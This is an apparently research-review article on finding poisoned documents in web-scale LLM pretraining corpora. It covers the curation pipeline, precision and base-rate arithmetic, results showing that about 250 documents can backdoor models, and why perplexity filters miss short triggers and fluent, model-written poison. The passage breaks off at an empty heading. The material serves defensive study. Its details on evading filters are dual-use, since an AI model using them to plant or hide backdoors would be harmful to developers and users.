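# Detecting poisoned documents in web-scale language model pretraining corpora

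## How web text becomes training data, and what it means to detect poison in it

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, mostly copied from the public web, and people read only a tiny part of it before training. Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore, in principle, get text into a future model's training data. Data poisoning is deliberately planting or altering text so that a model trained on it learns something its developer does not want. Whether a developer can find that text depends on how web pages become training data and on what counts as finding it.

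### Tokens, documents and the corpus

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "pruning" might be one token or two, "prun" and "ing". A document is one item of text, usually the text of a single web page. A pretraining corpus is the collection of documents, totaling billions to trillions of tokens, that developers first train a model on, before any training to follow instructions.

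*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from web pages alone. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a newer model, describes a mix of web pages, code, PDF files and synthetic text totaling 20.7 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a smaller corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need more than 37,000 years to read even this smaller corpus.

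### One page's way into a training set

A page about pruning apple trees on a gardener's own website, with a menu, a cookie notice, and a few readers' comments, would most likely enter a corpus through Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a new archive of the web about once a month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. A crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what they return, stores the page's raw HTML in a file format called WARC. Common Crawl also offers plain text in a format called WET. A series of steps called the curation pipeline then turns the raw pages into training text.

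First, a program extracts the article from the HTML and tries to leave out the menu and the cookie notice. Penedo and colleagues found that the WET files kept too much of this clutter, and that a model trained on text they extracted themselves from the WARC files did better. *DataComp-LM* (2024), another study of how to build training sets, likewise measured a gain of at least 2.5 points on its benchmark average. Extraction also matters for poisoning because it usually merges the gardener's article and the readers' comments into one stretch of plain text, with nothing to mark who wrote which part.

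*Olmo 3* documents the remaining steps in unusual detail. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives and ran them through a series of cheap rules:

- A blocklist of web addresses removed about 1% of the documents, mostly spam and adult sites.
- Length limits removed about 40%, the largest single cut.
- Further rules dropped pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and deleted single lines such as "read more...".
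- A language classifier kept a page only if it put the probability of English at 0.65 or higher.
- A last rule dropped any page with fewer than five sentences, or with a fifth or more of its sentences looking suspect (too many capitalised words, for instance).

The apple-tree page passes all of these, as 38.8 billion documents did. Renting computers for this stage cost about $11,300, or less than five cents per million documents processed.

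The next step was deduplication, because the same page appears in many archives. The software computed a hash of each text, a short number that in practice differs whenever the text differs, and kept one document per hash, which left 12.8 billion documents. The team then grouped near-copies using MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of tokens two documents share. They set a target of 80% similarity and kept the most recently crawled document in each group, which left 9.8 billion. A third pass cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents, such as standard footers. It shortened many documents but removed few, leaving 9.7 billion.

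Finally, a small classifier sorted the documents by topic and another scored them for quality. The team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and sampled the best documents up to about seven times. The web part of the finished mix has 3.15 billion documents and 4.51 trillion tokens. About one in 80 of the documents first counted remained, although many of those removed were copies. If the apple-tree page scores well, the model may train on it several times, including anything a stranger wrote in the comments.

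Other developers order the steps differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exact deduplication before filtering, which leaves 97 billion documents to filter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* adds a blocklist of known malicious domains and two fine-tuned language models that grade each page. Apart from the blocklist, none of these steps is meant to detect an attack. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that such filters are meant to remove low-quality text and that they score whole documents. They were not designed to detect a planted passage.

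### Poison, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned document is one that somebody placed or altered so that a model trained on it learns something the developer does not want. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The behaviour or text the trigger sets off is the payload.

A harmless example is a model that answers any question containing the words "marmalade lighthouse" with a recipe for leek soup, and answers every other question normally. The phrase is the trigger, the recipe is the payload, and the web pages from which the model learned this behavior are the poisoned documents. If 95 of 100 test questions containing the phrase produce the recipe, the attack success rate is 95%. The developer would see nothing wrong because they would have no reason to type the phrase.

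Poison can also work without a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models' preferences shifted in general. Such text may be semantically ordinary poison, meaning fluent writing on a normal subject, with no stray phrase or burst of nonsense to give it away.

The size of an attack can be measured by its poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents in the corpus, or by its poison rate, which is their share of the corpus's documents or tokens. If 10 documents in 10,000 are poisoned, the rate by documents is 0.1%, but if those 10 are twice as long as the rest, the rate by tokens is close to 0.2%. The choice between count and rate matters because Anthropic reports experiments in which 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training tokens, were enough to plant a simple backdoor in its largest test model.

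### How good is a check?

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, 20 of them poisoned, and a developer runs some automatic check over all of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are poisoned before any filtering, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the check flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, which is 18 of 67, or about 27%.

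So a check that catches nine poisoned documents in ten, and is wrong about only one clean document in twenty, still produces flags that are mostly mistaken. The reason is that clean documents are so much more numerous. The general relation is:

```
precision = (recall × prevalence) /
            (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))
```

If one document in a thousand is poisoned instead of 20, precision drops below 2% at the same recall and false positive rate. Recall and the false positive rate depend mainly on the detector and the kind of text it is run on, while precision also depends on prevalence. Readers can therefore infer very little about a detector's performance on a web corpus from its precision unless they also know the prevalence of poisoned documents in the test set.

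Classifiers in working pipelines make errors this large or larger. The topic classifier in *Olmo 3*, tested on 20,000 labelled documents, had a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.575 for adult content, so its flags were usually right but it missed more than two in five adult pages. Detecting poison is far harder, because adult sites are common and not usually disguised.

### Perplexity

One of the oldest automatic measures of text quality is perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is for a given language model to predict. The model reads the text token by token and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

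```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it) )
```

N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Two made-up texts of four tokens each show the range:

```
fluent:     probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25          perplexity ≈ 2.8
gibberish:  probabilities 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001    perplexity = 1,000
```

A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 1,000 equally likely ones. The score depends on the model used to measure it. According to Penedo and colleagues, an older corpus, CC-100, kept only text with low perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia. A rule like that can count against slang, poetry and price lists as well as nonsense, because none of them reads like an encyclopedia.

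Anthropic also used perplexity to test whether a backdoor meant to produce gibberish had worked in trained models. A jump in the perplexity of a model's output after the trigger showed that it had. High perplexity in a web page, by contrast, is at most a reason to suspect the page.

### Removing text and raising an alarm

A developer can delete a flagged document or treat it as a sign that someone is attacking the corpus.

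Wrongly deleting one page among billions does no measurable harm. Dropping all 67 flagged documents in the worked example throws away 49 clean ones, or 5% of the good text, and curators routinely accept far larger losses. Three rules that Penedo and colleagues added to their pipeline removed about 22% of the tokens in a test run and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. But the same team rejected an older punctuation rule because it would have removed around 30% of the tokens, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes every filtering decision as a tradeoff between corpus quality and token volume. Losses can also fall unevenly across topics. A classifier that Penedo and colleagues built to pick out educational pages thinned out text on business, entertainment and travel.

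An alarm takes more work because someone has to open the page, work out who wrote it and when, and look for others like it. In the example, that means 67 investigations, 49 of them into false alarms. At a prevalence far below 2%, nearly all the alarms would be false.

The two aims also require different things from a check. Deletion works if the poisoned documents left behind are too few for the attack to succeed, so it needs high recall but can tolerate poor precision. An alarm needs flags that are usually right, but it can miss most of the poison, because the developer can learn from a single confirmed page that an attack exists and get a phrase or website to search for. A filter can therefore be a sensible deletion rule but useless as an alarm, and a claim that a method "detects" poison is hard to judge without knowing which aim it serves.

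### Where a check can act

There are four points at which a developer can look for poison, and each offers different evidence.

1. On collection, the evidence is where a page came from and when: its address, its site, and any earlier copies. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that accept comments from anyone, and comparing snapshots of the same page from successive crawls. Comparison needs a past copy, though. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages, about a third, came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Collection is also the point at which to catch split-view poisoning, in which someone changes what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it.

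2. On each document, the evidence is the text itself. Rules, perplexity filters and quality classifiers all work here, as does a language-model judge, which is a language model asked to read a document and say whether to keep it. Such checks scale well because a computer can handle every document separately. Their weakness is that they see one document at a time and usually give it one score, so two planted sentences under a long and sensible article about apple trees may hardly move it.

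3. On the whole corpus, patterns show up that no single page reveals, such as the same odd phrase on 200 unrelated websites. Deduplication already compares documents with one another, but it looks for long shared passages, and a trigger may be only a few words long. A corpus index is better suited to the job. It is a data structure that finds and counts every occurrence of a string without reading the corpus again. Somebody still has to know which string to look up.

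4. After training, a developer can test the model for strange behaviour and then work back to the documents that taught it. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason: the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the defender can examine both the dataset and the finished model afterwards. Against that, a backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger, and Graf and colleagues note that repair may mean training the model again from scratch.

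## Finding 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions

The 250-document figure comes from a joint experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and researchers at two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each on data containing a known number of poisoned documents, and tested which models had acquired a backdoor. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs determines how prevalent they are in the corpus, and therefore how accurate a check has to be.

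### The 72 models

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of dataset size, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

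Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Because the payload was gibberish, the team measured the attack by comparing the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger. Text is already visibly broken when perplexity increases by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

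An average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the data fell steadily as the models grew (the two middle shares are arithmetic):

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

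Anthropic published charts of the backdoor's development during the same training runs. In the 7B and 13B models, perplexity after the trigger stayed low until the model had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply. In the 600M model, the climb came later, between about 150 and 250 documents, and at about the same point whether the team halved or doubled the clean data.

The team also tried a payload other than gibberish. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints, on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, regardless of the poison rate. The starting checkpoint also made little difference. Models resumed from early, midway and late in Pythia's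 training all learned the backdoor after four batches that consisted entirely of poison. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each update of its parameters, and Pythia's batches hold 1,024 texts, so this took about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that poison works less efficiently when it is packed densely into a few batches. The team guesses that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that contain poison.

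### A share or a number

Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the tokens, or a billion in every trillion. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then put them through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterward. The exception was a backdoor meant to switch off a model's safety training. They then tested the easiest attack, which again produced gibberish, at rates down to 0.0001% of tokens, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%.

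Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and their experiment couldn't show whether an attack needs a certain share of poisoned data or a certain amount. Souly and colleagues could test this because their datasets differed in size. The two teams' results are consistent as far as they can be compared. The 420,000 tokens that worked for Souly and colleagues lie between the 100,000 that had no clear effect in Zhang and colleagues' study and the million that did.

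Most of the later evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples and fitted a formula to the results. That formula implies that an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, but the raw results also clearly show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on dataset size.

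*SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in agents that call software tools, also finds that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor takes hold, but its threshold is several times 250. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000 examples.

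*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows, however, that dilution can protect a model in some range of poison counts. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect persisted at every amount of clean data up to 400,000 examples, where a batch held only 0.48 poisoned examples on average. This result is hard to apply to pretraining. If a batch holds two million tokens, roughly the size in the Pythia runs, about one batch in 500 would contain a poisoned document when training a 13B model (own calculation). Yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor the 13B models.

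*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a power law in the poison rate for how much worse a model becomes at ordinary text. The law does not predict whether a backdoor works, so it does not help settle whether that depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus.

### How far the 250 figure reaches

Gibberish is about the easiest payload to teach, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Harder backdoors do seem to need far more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 250 poisoned documents had no effect in any of five runs when the payload was a harmful command. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, at 260 billion tokens, is also small by current standards, less than a twentieth the size of the Olmo 3 mix.

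The 72 models also had no realistic post-training. When the team simulated it on the German-switching Pythia models by training them to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. That is somewhat reassuring, but the simulated training targeted exactly the behaviour the poison had taught, and a developer who doesn't know the payload cannot do that on purpose. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary post-training, and their gibberish backdoor survived it.

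A cautious developer should therefore take 250 as a low but realistic count for a simple attack and expect higher counts for complicated ones.

### One document in a million

The calculations from here on use assumed values and a hypothetical detector. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents make up about one in a million. The average for the web part of Olmo 3 works out to about 1,400 tokens, which would change the results little.

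A detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, which would be excellent for a text classifier, would flag 247 of the 250 poisoned documents and 260,000 of the 260 million clean ones. Its precision would be just under 0.1%, or roughly one correct flag in 1,050.

If attackers needed to poison 0.1% of the corpus, as researchers used to assume, the same detector would be far more precise. It would flag about 257,000 of the 260,000 poisoned documents, along with about 260,000 clean ones, so about half of its flags would be correct.

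A larger corpus lowers the share of flags that are correct, because each additional clean document is another chance of a false alarm. A corpus of ten trillion tokens, which is within the range of current practice, contains 10 billion documents. If the same 250 poisoned documents are planted in it, the detector flags 247 of them and 10 million clean ones, so about one flag in 40,000 is correct.

For half the flags to be right, the number of false flags has to equal the number of true ones:

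```
false positive rate ≈ recall × prevalence      (for 50% precision)

260 billion tokens:   0.99 × 250 / 260 million  ≈ 1 in 1,050,000
10 trillion tokens:   0.99 × 250 / 10 billion   ≈ 1 in 40 million
```

Even measuring false-positive rates this low would take some work. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,050,000 clean documents, a developer would have to run it on about 3 million clean documents without a single false flag. Confirming a rate below one in 40 million would take about 120 million clean documents, again with no false flags.

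A developer can reduce the number of false flags by running a second, slower check on only the flagged documents, then a third on what remains. Suppose each of these later checks keeps 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. At 260 billion tokens, the 260,000 false flags shrink to 2,600 and then to 26, while about 200 poisoned documents remain, so precision rises to almost 90%. At 10 trillion tokens, the same three stages leave about 1,000 clean documents alongside the 200 poisoned ones. These figures assume the checks make unrelated mistakes. All three are likely to wrongly flag garbled PDFs, spam lists and mistranslated pages, so the real gain would be smaller.

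The other way is to read a random sample of the flagged documents. Zhang and colleagues call manual checking of individual documents virtually impossible at this scale, which is true of the whole corpus but less obviously true of the flagged documents. At a precision of one in 1,050, reading about 3,150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, and finds three on average. At two minutes each, that takes about 105 hours. For the corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same chance requires reading about 121,000 documents, or two working years. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford either. But the reader has to recognise the poison on sight, and much of what a detector wrongly flags will also be nonsense. A page of gibberish would probably not alarm anyone until the same odd string turned up on a second page.

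### Why deletion is easier than an alarm

A developer who only wants to delete poisoned documents doesn't need this precision. Deleting all 260,000 flagged documents would remove 0.1% of the text, whereas Olmo 3's quality filter discarded 40%. The developer could accept a false positive rate of 5%, fifty times higher, to catch more of the poison.

Nor does deletion have to be complete. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to install a backdoor, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, then a filter only has to bring the number of survivors down to 100. For *n* planted documents:

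```
recall needed = 1 − 100 / n
```

For 250 planted documents, that is 60%. Even a filter with no information about poison could achieve part of this, since randomly removing 40% of all documents would leave about 150 of the 250.

However, an attacker can plant more poisoned documents. The table gives the recall needed and the reading required to raise an alarm at several poison counts, again for 260 million documents and a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

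| Planted documents | Recall needed to leave 100 | Precision of the flags | Flags to read for a 95% chance of finding one poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 0.1% | about 3,150 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.4% | about 790 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 3.7% | about 80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 28% | about 10 |

Each tenfold increase in planted documents cuts the filter's allowable miss rate by a factor of ten. It also makes the attack easier to notice, because a larger share of the flagged documents are poisoned. If an attacker plants 100,000 documents to overwhelm a filter, reading ten of the flagged documents should reveal the attack.

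The recall a filter needs depends on the ratio between the number of poisoned documents planted and the threshold, the number the attack needs to work. If an attacker plants ten times the threshold, the filter needs 90% recall, whether the threshold is 100 documents or 10,000. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so few poisoned documents are enough, but on these numbers that is true only when attackers plant many times more than they need. Planting pages is cheap compared with training a model, so developers should probably assume a high ratio and aim for near-perfect recall.

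### Documents made alike

The formula assumes that a filter catches or misses each poisoned document independently. If that were true, a filter with 60% recall would miss about 100 of 250 poisoned documents, with a standard deviation of about eight. A developer would need a recall of about 65% for a 95% chance of missing no more than 100.

The poisoned documents in an attack usually share features because one attacker makes them for one purpose, often with one program. A filter that catches one is therefore likely to catch the others. All the documents that Souly and colleagues planted end in a run of random tokens, so a perplexity filter should score nearly all of them as highly unusual. If the documents were fluent and written to a common plan, the same filter might miss all of them.

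An average recall of 60% could mean that a filter removes every poisoned document in 60% of attacks and none in the other 40%. On average, 100 of the 250 documents would survive, but any single attack would leave either 0 or 250. Recall measured on one kind of poison is therefore a poor guide to the next attack. The share of different attacks that a filter pushes below the threshold would be a more useful measure. Estimating that share requires testing the filter on many varied attacks, including some its designers did not anticipate.

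The similarity among poisoned documents helps the developer after an alarm, because a search that starts from one confirmed document can find others that the detector missed.

### The uncertain threshold

The 100 in the formula is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between. In Anthropic's charts of the 7B and 13B models, the effect begins to climb when the models have seen only slightly more than 100 poisoned documents, so a filter that leaves 130 might fail.

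The threshold also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, they needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest to get an attack success rate above 80%. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model. If a similar shift in pretraining lowered the threshold from 100 to 50, the recall needed against 1,000 planted documents would rise from 90% to 95%.

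Olmo 3 allows its best documents to be repeated up to seven times, so a hundred surviving poisoned documents that score well could appear 700 times in training. Souly and colleagues did not test in their main experiment whether a document repeated seven times counts as one poisoned document or seven. The difference could matter a great deal for poison that reads like ordinary text, but it hardly matters for random tokens, because they would score badly.

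A developer can allow for some of this by setting the target well below 100 surviving documents, for example at 20. The recall needed then rises from 60% to 92% if 250 documents were planted, and to 98% if 1,000 were.

### Why 250 repetitions do not stand out

All 250 documents contain the same trigger, so its frequency might reveal it. Deduplication will not catch so short a string, but a program could count every distinct string in the corpus and list the ones that look unusual.

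An estimate of how long that list would be can start from Zipf's law, a regularity that holds roughly in large bodies of text in any language. The law is that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. In symbols:

```
occurrences of the word with rank r       ≈  C / r
number of words that occur ≥ k times      ≈  C / k
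```

C is the number of occurrences of the most common word. To find it, treat the corpus as 260 billion words, and assume that the law holds all the way down to words that occur once. The occurrences of all the words must then add up to 260 billion:

```
C × (ln C + 0.58) ≈ 260 billion     →     C ≈ 11 billion
```

The most common word would make up about 4% of the text, close to the share of "the" in English. Dividing 11 billion by 250 gives 44 million distinct words that occur at least 250 times. About 18 million words occur between 200 and 300 times, and about 175,000 occur exactly 250 times. A "word" here is any string between spaces, so the list would consist largely of surnames, misspellings, part numbers, usernames, file names and scraps of computer code.

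The estimate is probably too high, because in real text the number of rare words tends to fall off faster than the simple law predicts. A steeper version of the law replaces r with r raised to a power *s* above 1. The results for 260 billion words are:

| Power *s* | Distinct words occurring at least 250 times | Of these or nearly so, between 200 and 300 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44 million | 18 million |
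| 1.2 | 8 million | 2.7 million |
| 1.5 | 540,000 | 150,000 |

A power of 1.5 would make a single word 38% of all text, so the bottom row is a lower bound that real text will not reach. Even in that row, about 150,000 other strings have counts similar to that of a trigger that occurs 250 times. The base rate problem therefore applies to strings as well as documents, since the trigger is one among hundreds of thousands or millions of harmless strings. A developer who doesn't know the poison count cannot even narrow the search to the right range of counts.

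Counting is even harder if the trigger is a phrase. The corpus has more distinct phrases than distinct words, and a short phrase made of common words may already occur thousands of times, in which case 250 more occurrences would not stand out.

Counting a string's occurrences helps more when a developer also checks another property of the string, such as what follows it. Random tokens always follow the trigger in the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, and very few other strings with similar counts can have that property. A program could search for this pattern, but only if somebody had already guessed that the payload was gibberish.

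## Perplexity filters on gibberish and on fluent poison

A perplexity filter discards documents whose perplexity is too high. It works without anyone having to guess the trigger, so in principle it can catch nonsense that nobody has thought to look for.

### How the filter scores a document

The scoring model is usually small because it has to process the whole corpus. A common choice has been the models from CCNet, a 2020 project for cleaning web text. According to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), these are 5-gram models for 48 languages, each trained on that language's Wikipedia. A 5-gram model estimates a token's probability from the four tokens before it, mainly by counting how often the full five-token sequence occurred in its training text.

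The filter then works in three steps:

1. The model reads the document, and the program turns its token probabilities into one perplexity score for the whole text.
2. The developer scores a sample of acceptable text and sets a threshold that only a small share of it, such as 5%, exceeds.
3. The program discards every document above the threshold.

A document's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, so *SynthCoder* (2025), a report on training code models, builds a separate filtered dataset for each model family.

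### Random tokens

Souly and colleagues planted gibberish documents that are about as hard to predict as text can be. Each has a clean opening of at most 1,000 characters, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict a random draw, so the lowest possible average perplexity on those tokens is about 200,000.

Another tokenizer will split the same strings into more and shorter pieces, which lowers the score per piece. The gibberish still gives the whole document a perplexity of at least 150 or so, averaged over the mean length of 1,680 tokens (own calculation). That minimum assumes a model that exactly matches the process that generated the text, and a model trained on prose should give a perplexity several times higher. Even the longest clean opening followed by the shortest run of gibberish lowers the minimum only to about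 120. For comparison, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured a median of 42 for pages from the FineWeb corpus with DistilGPT2, a small language model.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) plants backdoors during pretraining using undisguised text, and concludes that a simple perplexity filter could remove it. The paper reports an average perplexity of 8.6 under Llama 3.2 8B, which would normally indicate easy prose. That figure may be the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which would then be about 5,400, high enough to support the conclusion.

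A perplexity filter should therefore work well for deleting this kind of poison. Even a threshold high enough to spare nearly all ordinary pages would probably catch it.

### A few odd tokens in a long page

The filter does much worse when only a small part of a document is strange. Because the score is an average of logarithms, a page with an ordinary part and an odd part has the perplexity

```
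(perplexity of ordinary part)^(1 − f) × (perplexity of odd part)^f
```

where *f* is the odd part's share of the tokens. Take a 1,000-token article with a perplexity of 40, and suppose that ten of its tokens form a string with a perplexity of 10,000. The table gives the score of the stretch that contains the string, for three lengths of stretch (own calculation).

| Tokens scored together | Share that is odd | Perplexity |
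|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (whole page) | 1% | 42 |
| 100 | 10% | 70 |
| 20 | 50% | 630 |

The page score rises from 40 to 42, less than the difference between two ordinary articles. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a real case in the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Their document-level perplexity filter scored one document as clean even though it contained a phrase with its words scrambled. They also ran the filter on 445 film reviews that contained a rare-word trigger. The pass rate was only 3.4 percentage points lower than for the same reviews without the trigger, although a stray word should affect the score of a short review more than that of a long page.

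The obvious fix is to score short windows separately. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for the documents that a chatbot looks up before it answers, after finding that one score for the whole text was ineffective. It splits each text into chunks, compares the scores of the parts, and checks whether the difference falls outside the range seen in clean texts. This comparison can fail when both parts are strange, because their scores then differ little, so the paper adds a score that rises if any single chunk looks bad.

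However, every window is another chance of a false alarm. A page of 1,000 tokens has 50 windows of 20 tokens. If each clean window has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, about 5% of clean pages will have at least one that does, or 13 million pages in a corpus of 260 million. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but strange windows tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, though probably still in the millions.

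An older method looks for single words. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, removed each word of a sentence in turn and recorded how far the perplexity under GPT-2 fell:

```
suspicion of word i = perplexity of the sentence − perplexity without word i
```

If deleting a word makes the sentence much easier to predict, the word probably does not belong there. Qi and colleagues designed a method that removes such words from the inputs of a model that might already have a backdoor. Across five attacks on text classifiers, it lowered the attack success rate by up to 56 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy on clean text by about one point.

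In one experiment on film reviews with rare-word triggers, the method removed 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed were triggers. The 56% figure depends on every review containing a trigger. On clean reviews, the method still removed at least one word from 29%, mostly rare words. Losing a word rarely changes whether a review reads as positive, so these errors do little harm when the aim is to clean an input. But they would produce too many false alarms to be useful for flagging web pages. At the same error rate, a page of 20 such sentences would have a 99.9% chance of containing at least one flagged word (own calculation).

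Qi and colleagues also tried the method on training data. Removing suspicious words before training a BERT classifier cut the success rate of a rare-word backdoor from 100% to about 13%. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, the success rate fell by only 3 points, because the method left enough of the sentence for the classifier to learn the backdoor.

ONION mostly fails to stop later attacks that do not depend on a stray word. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it against several of them on a news classification task. ONION reduced one attack's success rate to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model. Another attack's success rate stayed at 100%, and that of an attack triggered by the text's emotional style stayed above 98%.

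### Poison that scores better than clean text

A filter for high perplexity relies on poison being harder to predict than clean text. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested a case in which poison is easier to predict. BenchDoor is their name for poisoned data that plants a backdoor while raising a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. They scored the inputs of three datasets with GPT-2, comparing the poisoned examples with an equal number of clean ones, and set the threshold to allow at most 5% false positives.

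| Dataset | Trigger | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | format of the answer labels | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.80% |
| TweetEval (tweets) | text about AI | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject (sensitive but harmless requests) | two of the sensitive topics | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

Flagging 5% of the inputs at random would have caught about 5% of the poison, so the filter did worse than chance on all three. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random scoring gives 0.5. On the tweets, the filter's AUROC was below 0.1, meaning poisoned inputs usually scored lower than clean ones.

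These percentages come from benchmark and fine-tuning data and are not estimates of the rates for a web corpus. The texts are short, and the poison made up between 2% and 10% of the examples in the main experiments, compared with about one document in a million in the pretraining case. Wu and colleagues also generated the poisoned texts about AI, while the clean ones were real tweets with slang and hashtags, so the filter may have separated generated text from human tweets rather than poisoned text from clean text. On MMLU, where the poisoned questions differ from clean ones mainly in how their answer labels look, the scores hardly differ.

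The confound probably exists on the web as well, though, because an attacker who wants hundreds of fluent documents will most likely have a language model write them. Such a model favours probable words, and those are the words that another language model predicts easily. Other studies with different scoring models point the same way:

- *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) measured an average of 7.8 for biased responses planted in instruction-tuning data and 14.1 for benign ones, using Gemma2-27B.
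- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured a median of 31 for Poison Fountain's text and 42 for FineWeb pages, although 70% of the Poison Fountain text they checked by hand contained a defect such as a false claim or broken logic.
- *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the written-out reasoning used to fine-tune models, found that a threshold strict enough to catch 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones.

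Perplexity filters also let through fluent text that is harmful in other ways. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites earlier findings that harmful content persists after perplexity filtering, with hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages.

### Flagging unusually low perplexity

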